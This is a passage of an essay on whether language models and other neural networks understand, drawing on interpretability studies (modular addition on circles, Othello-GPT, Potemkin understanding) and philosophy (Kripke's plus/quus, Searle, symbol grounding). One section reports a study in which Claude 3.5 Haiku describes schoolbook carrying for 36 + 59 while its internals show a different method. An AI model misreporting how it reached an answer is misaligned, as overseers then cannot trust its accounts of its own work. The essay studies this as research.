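(0.43 × 0.62) + (−0.90 × −0.78) = 0.97

and these are the coordinates of 2.

The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, still score 0.62. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score more than 0.998, and a tiny inaccuracy could tip the choice. The network gets round this by doing the same sum on several circles at once. On each circle a number counts for *k* steps instead of one, with a different *k* every time, so different wrong answers come close on different circles. Adding up the scores puts the right answer far ahead, as it does here with three circles for 3 + 6 modulo 7:

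| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

For the modulus of 113, the network used five circles.

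Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. They switched off the circle method to measure how well the memorised answers did alone, then switched off everything else to measure the circle method alone. The circle method had developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy became nearly perfect only while weight decay was removing those answers. For much of its training, the network therefore had both the memorised answers and the rule, but its test scores showed little effect from the rule.

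Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network grasps the principle behind the sums, because it relies on facts of geometry, uses one method for thousands of answers, and gets new sums right. But nearly the same is true of the man who multiplies by rote. The network can't explain why its method works. It also needs more training to adapt the method to a clock with 114 hours, whereas a person who saw why the circle works would only have to change one number.

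### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines what happens inside the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, including when it adds 36 and 59. The model works on the sum along several paths at once, as Beckmann and Queloz also describe. One path estimates the rough size of the answer, about 92. Another uses only the last digits and computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model then prints 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

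When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They had found nothing inside the model that matched this. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made the right answer more likely. Ordinary training on text includes no check that the explanation matches the method.

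The explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, so a child could learn to add from it, but it misdescribes what the model did. A good explanation from a model is therefore poor evidence of how the model found the answer, and finding out how the model adds wouldn't show whether it can explain addition.

Other language models seem to add in a similarly piecemeal way. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that a small share of a model's neurons did most of its arithmetic, and that each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For instance, one might be active when the answer falls within a certain range and raise the probability of every answer in that range. No single neuron adds the numbers. The researchers called the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and found that it accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

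It would be unfair to call this memorising, since rough size and last digit are good reasons to prefer one answer to another. The woman who understands multiplication might also check 312 by noticing that 13 × 24 must be around 300 and end in 2. But she knows why the check works and when it isn't enough. An estimate that could be wrong by 20, for example, leaves several numbers with the right last digit. A bag of heuristics has no general method to use when its patterns aren't enough.

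### Rules and shortcuts in the same model

Beckmann and Queloz think the question of whether language models understand is too crude, because a single model contains many different mechanisms. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and tie each to something researchers have found inside networks.

They call the most basic kind *conceptual understanding*. A model has it when one internal state represents the same thing however that thing appears in the input. Researchers at Anthropic found such a state for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model. It was active when text in several languages named or described the bridge, and when the input was a photograph of it. To test whether the model used this state, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

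*State-of-the-world understanding* means representing facts about how things are, and sometimes keeping track as they change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello without ever seeing a board or the rules. Players often flip each other's discs, so a disc's colour may have changed since three moves ago. Researchers could read the state of almost every square from the network's internal numbers. At first they needed a second neural network, but a much simpler calculation was enough once they looked for "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". When they altered the internal numbers to flip a disc, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than correct moves would be, because it shows that the network used its representation of the board rather than merely containing traces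 of it.

*Principled understanding* is a hold on the rule that connects many facts, and the circle method is Beckmann and Queloz's example.

Models use these mechanisms alongside simpler ones. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more on rules of thumb, perhaps because few moves are left. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. They also describe an experiment in which researchers separated the weights a model uses for many kinds of input from those it needs only in particular cases. Removing the specialised weights suppressed the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

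When several mechanisms contribute to a model's answer, a sound rule among them can be outweighed. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly handles the form of a logical argument, whatever the argument is about. Yet the same models are less likely to accept a valid argument if it says that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are "institutions", because mechanisms that respond to the strange content outweigh the one that follows the logic. So finding a good rule inside a model doesn't show that the rule decided a particular answer.

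Freeborn reaches a similar view of neural networks in general, which he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He thinks these networks often understand something, but in pieces that each work in a limited area, and in terms that don't match the natural way of describing the subject. He doesn't apply this directly to language models. He says we would have to ask whether they understand language, and then separately whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

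### Good directions on an impossible map

If a model's knowledge is in pieces, its answers might each be right and still not fit together. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues tested this by training a network on street directions in Manhattan. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, it gave accurate directions between two points 99 per cent of the time. But the directions could not all have come from a single map. When the researchers tried to draw the map they implied, they got invented roads, some of which crossed Central Park or cut diagonally through the grid.

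Changing the cases exposed the problem, as it does with the man who multiplies by rote. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent, whereas a person who knew the map would have found a detour.

Vafa and other colleagues later tried something similar with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted very accurately where each planet would go next. Newton explained such orbits with a single law of gravity. To test whether the network had found that law, the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, then looked for a formula that fitted its outputs. Instead of Newton's law, they got a formula that made no physical sense and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The network had learned to continue orbits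 without finding what they have in common, so in Wilkenfeld's terms it lacked the kernel.

Both of these networks were small and trained on one kind of data, so they don't show how a large language model would do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the researchers scored its failures to apply them from 0 (no failures) to 1 (no better than guessing). The failure score was 0.55 for recognising examples, which means a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples.

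Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. A student who defines a sonnet correctly can usually recognise one. If a model can fail in ways that no person would, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands. This seems persuasive, since a model could learn a definition word for word from its training text. The memoriser who learned the sentence "because 13 is 1 plus 4 plus 8" would also do well on definitions.

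In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues made Centaur, a model that predicts how people behave, by further training a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They reported that it predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological theories did, and that it still worked when they changed the story around a task or the task itself. Wei Liu and Nai Ding suspected that it had overfitted, or learned the quirks of its training data. When they replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original experiment.

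Ignoring the instruction counts against Centaur only because it was trained to predict people, and a person told to choose option A would have chosen it. Binz and colleagues' own tests show that Centaur can cope with some changes, but Liu and Ding's test suggests that it sometimes does so without using the instructions. A theory of how people make decisions could hardly leave those out.

The language models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, and no comparable figures seem to have appeared for the models of 2026. Newer models have made some other evidence out of date. Beckmann and Queloz note that language models have more trouble than people with the ARC puzzles, which require working out a new rule from a few examples. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs these tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5 per cent on the original set. On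 the interactive tasks of ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve, the best model in March scored about half a per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives a like-for-like figure of 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These results make it hard to maintain that models can only apply rules they found in training. But like the Manhattan network's good score, they don't show what happens inside the models.

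### People take shortcuts too

People also have both rules and shortcuts, and are sometimes wrong about which they are using. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

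In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries* (1998), Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern describe a closer parallel to Claude's account of carrying. They gave schoolchildren sums like 18 + 24 − 24, where the answer is the first number. Most of the children began to use this shortcut, answering too quickly to have done the calculation, but still said that they had added and then subtracted, the method they had learned at school. Many described the shortcut correctly soon afterwards.

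A false account of one's own method therefore can't show a lack of understanding, because these children gave one just when they had understood how the sums worked. Shortcuts can't show it either, because people also take them. They are more likely to accept an argument when they find its conclusion believable, whether or not it is valid.

Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot, while nothing seems to have overall control of the mechanisms in a language model. They probably overrate people a little, since Skemp's pupil, who got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6, did not override anything. But the woman who understands multiplication may well add 36 and 59 by rough size and last digit, and if the result looks odd, she can go back to the tens and units and find out what went wrong. A reasoning model can do something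 similar by working out a sum in two ways and comparing the results before it answers. The text it produces along the way is at least part of the calculation, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. But the network still has to produce every step, and it may produce "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" from a rule, from a bag of heuristics or from memory.

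## Can an approximation of understanding be understanding?

A bag of heuristics that usually gets sums like 36 + 59 right approximates addition. Nobody understands anything completely, so every person's understanding falls short of something better. Yet when people say that a language model *only* approximates understanding, they usually mean that it doesn't understand. Whether an approximation is good enough to count as understanding depends on what it approximates.

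### Close answers

Neural networks can come as close as anyone likes to the right answers, within limits. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989, is about continuous functions, whose outputs never jump when the input changes slightly. Choose any continuous function *f*, a limited range of inputs such as the numbers from −1 to 1, and a margin of error ε, however small. There is then a neural network *g* such that

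|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in the range.

The theorem doesn't establish how big the network must be, whether training would find it, or what it does outside the range. It holds for every continuous function, so a network can match a curve that follows the outline of some hills as closely as it can match one that follows a simple law.

A short formula shows what can go wrong outside the range. Imagine a point moving anticlockwise round a circle of radius 1, starting at the far right. After it has travelled a distance *x*, its height above the centre is the sine of *x*. For small distances, *x* − *x*³/6 gives almost the same number.

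| *x* | sin *x* | *x* − *x*³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −0.96 | −15.8 |

At *x* = 5, the formula puts the point nearly sixteen units below the centre of a circle whose radius is 1. Adding terms extends the useful range, so that with eight terms the formula gives −0.96 at 5. But every such formula fails if *x* is large enough, because its value grows without limit while the point's height stays between −1 and 1.

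Someone who knows what a sine is can see that −15.8 must be wrong, and she can still use the formula to get a good answer. Once round the circle is about 6.28, so a point that has gone 5 forwards is in the same place as one that has gone 1.28 backwards. Putting −1.28 into the formula gives −0.93, which is close to the true value. Her understanding can't consist in having the formula, since someone who has never heard of the circle can use it equally well at 0.5. Replacing 5 with −1.28 doesn't prove that she understands either, because anyone could learn that trick by rote, and programmers build it into software. But if somebody asks how far the point is to the right of the centre, instead of how high it is, she can work out how to change the method.

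### Plus and quus

Perhaps, then, we should ask which rule someone is following instead of looking at their answers. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) argues that this is much harder to determine than it seems.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains his example. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A "bizarre skeptic" tells her that she should have answered 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, which we can call quus:

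*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she has added bigger numbers, the sceptic can replace 57 with a number bigger than any she has used. She may remember learning a general rule, such as counting out two heaps of stones, pushing them together and counting them all. But she has only counted heaps of a limited size, so the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that gives a different result for larger heaps.

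The sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and everything that went through her mind, and asks which of these made it true that she meant plus. Kripke considered her dispositions to answer, her mental images and any special feeling she might have had, and thought none of them did. The same argument applies to what she means now, and to any other word. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", but he accepted that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic asks for.

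The approximation *x* − *x*³/6 for sin *x* becomes inaccurate outside a limited range. Kripke's puzzle about whether the woman means plus or quus doesn't depend on a wrong answer, since it would remain even if she died before reaching a sum on which the two differ.

### Machines that add the way puppets walk

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, used Kripke's puzzle to argue that machines never add at all. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, defends the argument, which goes roughly like this:

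1. Formal thinking, such as adding, is always determinate.
2. Physical processes are never determinate.
3. Therefore formal thinking is not a physical process.

A process is determinate, in this sense, if it definitely carries out one function and no conflicting one. Ross supports the first premise by pointing out that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Her adding covers every pair of numbers, including numbers too long for her to say. He calls the list of inputs and outputs "the logical tail of the comet" because it follows from the function but isn't the function.

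The argument for the second premise uses a function that matches addition for the next 10⁴⁰ years and then gives answers that are one too high. An adding machine will rust away long before then, so everything it does fits this function as well as it fits addition. Running the machine for ever might not settle which function it carries out, since two functions can match on all the even numbers and differ on some odd ones. Kripke's sceptic would say that there is no fact about which function the machine carries out. Ross thinks that it carries out neither and only "adds the way puppets walk", because nothing counts as adding unless it is definitely adding.

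Ross has a good reason to insist on exactness. Arguments of the form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*" are valuable because they can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A form that only *nearly* always avoids this is invalid, so in logic an approximation doesn't count as the real thing.

Ross meant his standard to separate people from machines, but it also excludes the many people who calculate without understanding. By adding he means a form of understanding, which he distinguishes from "guessing, estimating, or following a routine or algorithm". The man who halves and doubles by rote is following a routine, so in Ross's sense he doesn't really multiply.

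### People run out of numbers too

The obvious reply to Ross is that human behaviour is also finite and full of mistakes. Each person has added only a limited number of pairs of numbers, and their answers fit quus-like functions as well as a machine's do.

We might still say that people follow the rule for addition, by distinguishing competence from performance. A person's competence is the rule she has mastered, and her performance is what she produces with limited energy, paper and lifespan. Ross relies on something like this distinction when he says the length of a sum has nothing to do with what adding is. But then others can apply it to machines too. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1, and an engineer would say that it adds but has run out of room.

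It is hard to say what competence consists of. Simon Blackburn compares it to the fragility of a glass. A glass on earth is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before getting there. In the same way, a person might be disposed to give the right sum for numbers too big for her ever to think about. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass would not have to change to break there, whereas the person would need a vastly larger brain to add such numbers. With a brain the size of the universe she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say she has the potential to do so now.

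Mistakes raise a separate problem for the view that what a person means depends on how they are disposed to answer. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that he adds badly, but on this view he seems to be computing some other function correctly. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people give in normal situations, when nothing is interfering with their thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this helps only if we can rule out that someone means a quus-like function and gets it wrong in normal situations too.

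The same problem arises for machines. Feser, following Kripke, says we can't tell from a machine's physical properties whether an odd result is a malfunction. That depends on what the machine is supposed to do, and we have to ask its designer to find that out.

Selection may explain what something is supposed to do even if nobody designed it. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that doesn't pump has failed. Ruth Millikan and others have tried to explain meaning in a similar way, and *Solving Kripke/Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Paradox* (2002) draws on their work to try to answer Kripke's sceptic. This approach seems to suit neural networks. When a network is trained to add, its weights are adjusted according to how close its answers are to the correct sums, so we can say it makes a mistake if it later gives 5 for 68 + 57. This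 would be true even if nobody designed its method, as nobody designed the circle method that one network learned for adding.

Feser takes an objection from Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's example, dogs have evolved a brain structure that helps them get meat, but a dog would be just as satisfied with vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted exactly like meat. Putnam thinks there is no fact about whether evolution selected the structure for detecting meat or for detecting anything with that look, smell and taste. Training leaves a similar gap, because the sums a network trained on also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than those in the sums. So training can explain why a wrong answer to one of those sums is a mistake, but something else has to explain why a wrong answer to a new sum is a mistake.

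David Lewis thought that the difference between plus and quus could settle which one a person means. Someone who adds does the same thing for large numbers as for small ones, while someone who "quadds" has to switch to something else. Lewis concluded that addition is a more natural thing to mean. Boghossian doubts that the same idea of naturalness could apply both to properties such as colours and to mathematical functions. But if Lewis's answer works for people, it's hard to see why it wouldn't work for networks, since it doesn't depend on what the adder is made of.

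### Does Ross's premise survive Kripke?

Ross's argument requires human thought to be determinate in a way that machines are not. But the sceptic's original argument was about a person. She could examine her own mind as thoroughly as she liked and still find nothing there that ruled out quus. So Ross needs some other reason to say that she was definitely adding.

His reason is that denying it defeats itself. To claim that people never really add, I have to know what adding is, so I have already had a thought that is definitely about addition. Feser also argues that if our thoughts never had a definite form, none of our arguments would be valid, including the sceptic's.

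This is persuasive against someone who says that people don't add, but Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, lets us say that they do. He stops looking for a fact about the woman that makes her mean plus, and says that we can properly describe her as meaning plus if her answers agree with those of the people around her. Feser borrows John Searle's objection that Kripke must then know that by "agreement" he means agreement and not "quagreement". The objection seems fair, but it leaves Kripke in the same difficulty as everyone else and doesn't show that Ross has escaped it.

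Feser prefers the view that meaning "plus" is a basic state that can't be explained in terms of anything else. The sceptic can reinterpret a word or a mental picture because it is distinct from its meaning. According to Feser, a concept is nothing apart from its meaning, so there is nothing to reinterpret. Kripke called a similar view "desperate" because it leaves the nature of the state completely mysterious. Feser replies that a mystery is better than an incoherent theory.

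So the premise holds in one respect, since even Kripke doesn't want to say that we never mean addition. But then Kripke's puzzle can't separate people from machines, as Ross wants it to. If adding requires some further fact that rules out quus, people don't count as adding any more than machines do. If a person can mean plus without any such fact, because meaning is basic, then failing to find one about a machine doesn't show that the machine means nothing.

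Ross could appeal to Boghossian's argument that if what we mean is determinate, facts that don't involve meaning can't settle it. But then two people could apparently be physically identical and still mean different things by "plus", and it would be very hard to find out which people or machines meant anything. Other philosophers who think meaning is basic say only that we can't explain it in other terms. On their view, the state of someone's brain might settle what she means even though nobody could work it out by studying her neurons, and the same could be true of a network.

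Even a determinate calculation isn't enough for understanding *why*. Suppose we knew that the rote calculator was following the halving and doubling rule and not some quus-like rival. He still wouldn't know why he has to cross out the even rows.

### Storms and sums

Ross also compares a calculating machine to a flight simulator, in which people really train but don't really fly. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle argued that nobody should expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hero of Dneprov's story about the students in the stadium also concludes that even the most perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

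However, some of what happens in a simulator is real. A trainee pilot might have to work out how much fuel she needs to fly 600 kilometres in an imaginary aircraft that burns 3 litres per kilometre. She burns no fuel, but 1,800 litres is the right answer to a real sum. Similarly, if a laptop simulates a pocket calculator, and the simulated calculator shows 312 for 13 × 24, nobody would say that the real multiplication still needs doing. Unlike a simulated storm, which lacks the water that makes a real storm wet, a simulated sum doesn't seem to lack anything that a sum needs.

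Ross would disagree, because he thinks machines process only representations of numbers, while people process the numbers themselves. But someone who multiplies with a pencil also works on numerals. If she is doing real arithmetic and the laptop isn't, it must be because something connects her numerals to numbers. The comparison with the storm doesn't show whether the laptop lacks that connection.

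Searle thinks understanding is more like rain than like a sum, because brains produce it through their biology. But explaining why something is so and reasoning about changed cases don't obviously require any particular material. When the woman who understands multiplication tried dividing by three, she worked out that a row counts twice if the remainder is 2. If a program reproduced all of her reasoning, it would be odd to say that it had only simulated finding this out. Searle could answer that grasping the facts also takes something the program lacks, such as a conscious experience of seeing why. The simulation would then leave out something essential, as the simulated storm leaves out the water, but Searle would have to show that understanding requires it.

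"Simulation" can also mean something much less demanding, such as an animated film of someone multiplying 13 by 24. The film shows the right figures in the right order, but it can't be used to work out 14 × 24. Block's machine is like a collection of such films, with one for every question that anyone could ask. The reply about arithmetic therefore applies only to a simulation that reproduces the reasoning, and researchers have to look inside a language model to find out whether it does that.

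### Understanding more and understanding less

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, defines the best possible understanding of something as knowing everything about it, with that knowledge as well connected as it could be. On his account, everyone else understands it to the degree that their knowledge approximates this ideal. When we say simply that someone understands something, we mean that she knows enough about it for the task at issue.

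The standard for understanding can therefore change with the task. Kelp discusses Daniel Wilkenfeld's example of a pupil whose primary school teachers could truthfully say that he or she understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee choosing a professor of geography would have to deny it.

If Kelp is right, nearly all human understanding is an approximation. But to understand something, a person has to approximate complete and connected knowledge of it, and correct answers are only a small part of that knowledge. A pupil who does another hundred multiplications by rote gets a hundred more right answers without coming any closer to knowing why the method works.

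Kelp argues for his account partly by criticising others, including the view that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. Peter Lipton's counterexample to this view is Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. Suppose heavy things fall faster than light ones, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, heavy things can't fall faster just because they are heavy. Lipton thinks that someone who follows this understands why weight makes no difference, even though she has learned only that the alternative is impossible, not what makes things fall as they do.

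Kareem Khalifa responds that explanations set the standard for understanding, so someone who lacks an explanation can still understand to the extent that she gets benefits similar to those an explanation would provide. He and Kelp both measure understanding by how close it comes to an ideal, but they disagree about what the ideal is.

Other philosophers emphasise what people can do with a mental picture of something. Kelp objects with the example of a woman who makes up a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can draw conclusions from her story and correct small errors in it. Even if the story were true, it wouldn't help her understand how elephants evolved, because she invented it. A language model can also produce a detailed explanation that nothing supports, and its answers to follow-up questions may fit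 it very well.

Kelp also imagines someone who knows everything, including what follows from what, but can't draw inferences, and thinks that this person would understand everything. That is less convincing, because he sounds rather like Block's machine, with beliefs in place of stored replies. Even if Kelp is right about him, people who aren't omniscient keep meeting new cases. It would be strange to say that one of them knew how the facts were connected if this never helped her work out anything new.

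An account like Kelp's also needs a way to weigh how much a person knows against how well connected that knowledge is. Someone who has memorised all 8,100 products of two-digit numbers may know many more products than the woman who understands the method, but the memoriser is further from understanding why it works. Whether someone counts as understanding also depends on the task used as the standard. If the task is only to say what 13 × 24 is, the memoriser knows enough. To distinguish understanding from having the answer, the task has to include explaining the answer or dealing with a changed case.

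### Learning from false assumptions

Nobody can know something that is false, so it may seem that false beliefs could never bring anyone closer to Kelp's ideal. Yet scientists often explain things with assumptions that they know to be false. The ideal gas law says that

*PV* = *nRT*

where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature above absolute zero, and *R* a constant. If you halve the volume without changing the temperature, the pressure doubles. The usual explanation imagines the molecules as points that have no size and don't attract one another. In half the space, they hit the walls twice as often.

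Real molecules do have a size and attract one another. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and atmospheric pressure, the law predicts a pressure about 0.5% too high. If you squeeze the same gas into 1/24 of the volume, the prediction is more than 10% too high. Like *x* − *x*³/6, the law works well within a certain range.

Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they help us understand real gases by showing a pattern that a full description of the molecules would hide, and that science wouldn't necessarily be better without them. On her view, a theory only has to be true enough for its purpose.

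Henk de Regt also denies that understanding requires a true theory. As Kelp describes it, de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand something if they have a theory of it whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. For example, someone who imagines a gas as a crowd of moving points can see that heating it in a closed container makes the points move faster and hit the walls harder, so the pressure rises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Regt considers the feeling of understanding neither necessary nor sufficient for actually understanding something.

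Michael Strevens and Khalifa reply that the central part of the explanation still has to be true. Strevens thinks a good explanation identifies what made a difference. Textbook explanations of why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure often leave out collisions between the molecules. He takes this as a way of saying that the collisions make no difference to the result, which is true. Khalifa allows some inaccuracy, but he thinks a person understands why something is so only if her belief about what explains it is at least approximately true.

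The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Greco's distinction between what someone understands and what helps her understand it, which makes this disagreement seem smaller. For example, a good map of Midtown Manhattan can help someone understand how the streets are arranged. Similarly, the crowd of points may be a false picture that helps people grasp something true about how a gas's pressure depends on its volume. Elgin can say that people wouldn't understand this as well without the picture, and Strevens can say that the picture wouldn't help if the pressure didn't depend on the volume in roughly that way.

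The theory of phlogiston shows why understanding requires something central to be true. It held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can't absorb any more. Someone who believed this could work out that the candle would burn for longer in a bigger jar. On de Regt and Dieks's account, he seems to have understood burning. But he might also expect a metal to get lighter when it burns, whereas it gets heavier because it combines with oxygen from the air. He was right that the candle depends on the amount of air but wrong about why, so it seems fair to say that he understood the dependence but not the reason for it.

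Multiplying by halving and doubling also starts from the not quite true idea that the product never changes. For 16 × 24 it holds, because 8 × 48, 4 × 96, 2 × 192 and 1 × 384 all equal 384. For 13 × 24 it fails at the first step, because dropping the remainder gives 6 × 48, which is 288. A pupil who trusted the idea completely would keep halving until he reached 1 and answer 192. The same idea does no harm to the woman who understands the method, because she knows it fails whenever the number on the left is odd, and she adds back what is missing.

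People can understand part of something without knowing where they are mistaken. The child who thinks that humans descended from apes doesn't know what is wrong with that belief, but she is right that species change and that humans and apes are related. Elgin is right to give her some credit. But the child might not be able to explain why there are still apes, because her mistake affects the answer.

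### What would make the approximation better?

We can tell these kinds of approximation apart by asking how each could improve. Adding terms makes the formula for sines more accurate, but nobody would learn about the circle from the extra terms. Someone who has memorised a few products can learn thousands more and still not know why any of them is right. An imitator can memorise more explanations until nobody can catch her out, and still be reciting them. Someone who understands may also give approximate answers, as the woman does when she rescues the formula for sines, but accurate answers and a convincing imitation never amount to understanding.

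A pupil who knows that six 48s are three 96s, but not what happens to the leftover 24, partly understands the method. She will understand it fully once she learns the missing reason, but partial understanding is still understanding. A model would also have partial understanding if it had some of the right connections and used them to reach its answers.

A system can move from one kind of approximation to another. The network that adds on a circle began by memorising its sums. Training that penalised large weights as well as wrong answers then led it to a method that connects those sums.

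## Does understanding need experience or contact with the world?

Neither contact with the world nor conscious experience is enough for understanding. The man who multiplies by rote has counted eggs and small change all his life, and he is conscious while he fills in his columns, but he doesn't know why he crosses out the even rows. Likewise, a learner who is conscious and has contact with the world can read out a model's explanation without following it.

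Understanding might still require experience or contact with the world. A language model learns mostly from text, and few people are confident that it experiences anything. If either is required, a model without it wouldn't understand why the method drops the even rows, even if it could explain the method and adapt it to dividing by three.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. She looks up one string of shapes and finds only more strings, which she has to look up in turn. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, because she never gets from the shapes to the things they stand for. A codebreaker can sometimes decipher an unknown script, but he already knows a language and what people tend to write about.

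Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is whatever connects symbols to the things they are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad asked a narrower question than Searle. Harnad wanted to know how a machine's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, whether or not the machine understood them. He also thought that tying symbols to what a machine senses could solve the problem.

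In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the same worry to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts it and replies in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it has no useful reply because it knows nothing about bears.

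Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail in a similar way if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions quite plausibly, so they change the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch, and report that the messages still seem meaningless. But people could test Bender and Koller's prediction that the octopus would fail, while the new version relies only on an intuition, much like the one about Searle's room.

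### Searle inside the robot

According to the robot reply, Searle's program lacks understanding because it is shut in a room. If it ran in a robot with a camera and arms, the robot could see hamburgers and pick them up, which would connect its word for hamburger to actual hamburgers.

Searle answered in 1980 by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He still only matches shapes and learns nothing about hamburgers. He added that people who make this reply give up the view he was attacking, since they admit that running a program isn't enough without some causal connection to the outside world.

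Searle was right about that. His main answer has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it considers only what the man inside would know. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had tested one odd kind of connection between symbols and the world, with a man in the middle of it, and that it might be the wrong kind. The objection is fair, but it is incomplete until someone describes the right kind.

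### Meaning without coconuts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used both names without knowing this.

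Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make stamps of clear glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. Nobody thought of all these when learning the word, yet we recognise them as stamps because we pay for them and attach them to something to get it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. When credit cards appeared, people saw at once that they could buy stamps with them.

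Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. But the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted them very well without finding Newton's law, which slightly weakens the comparison.

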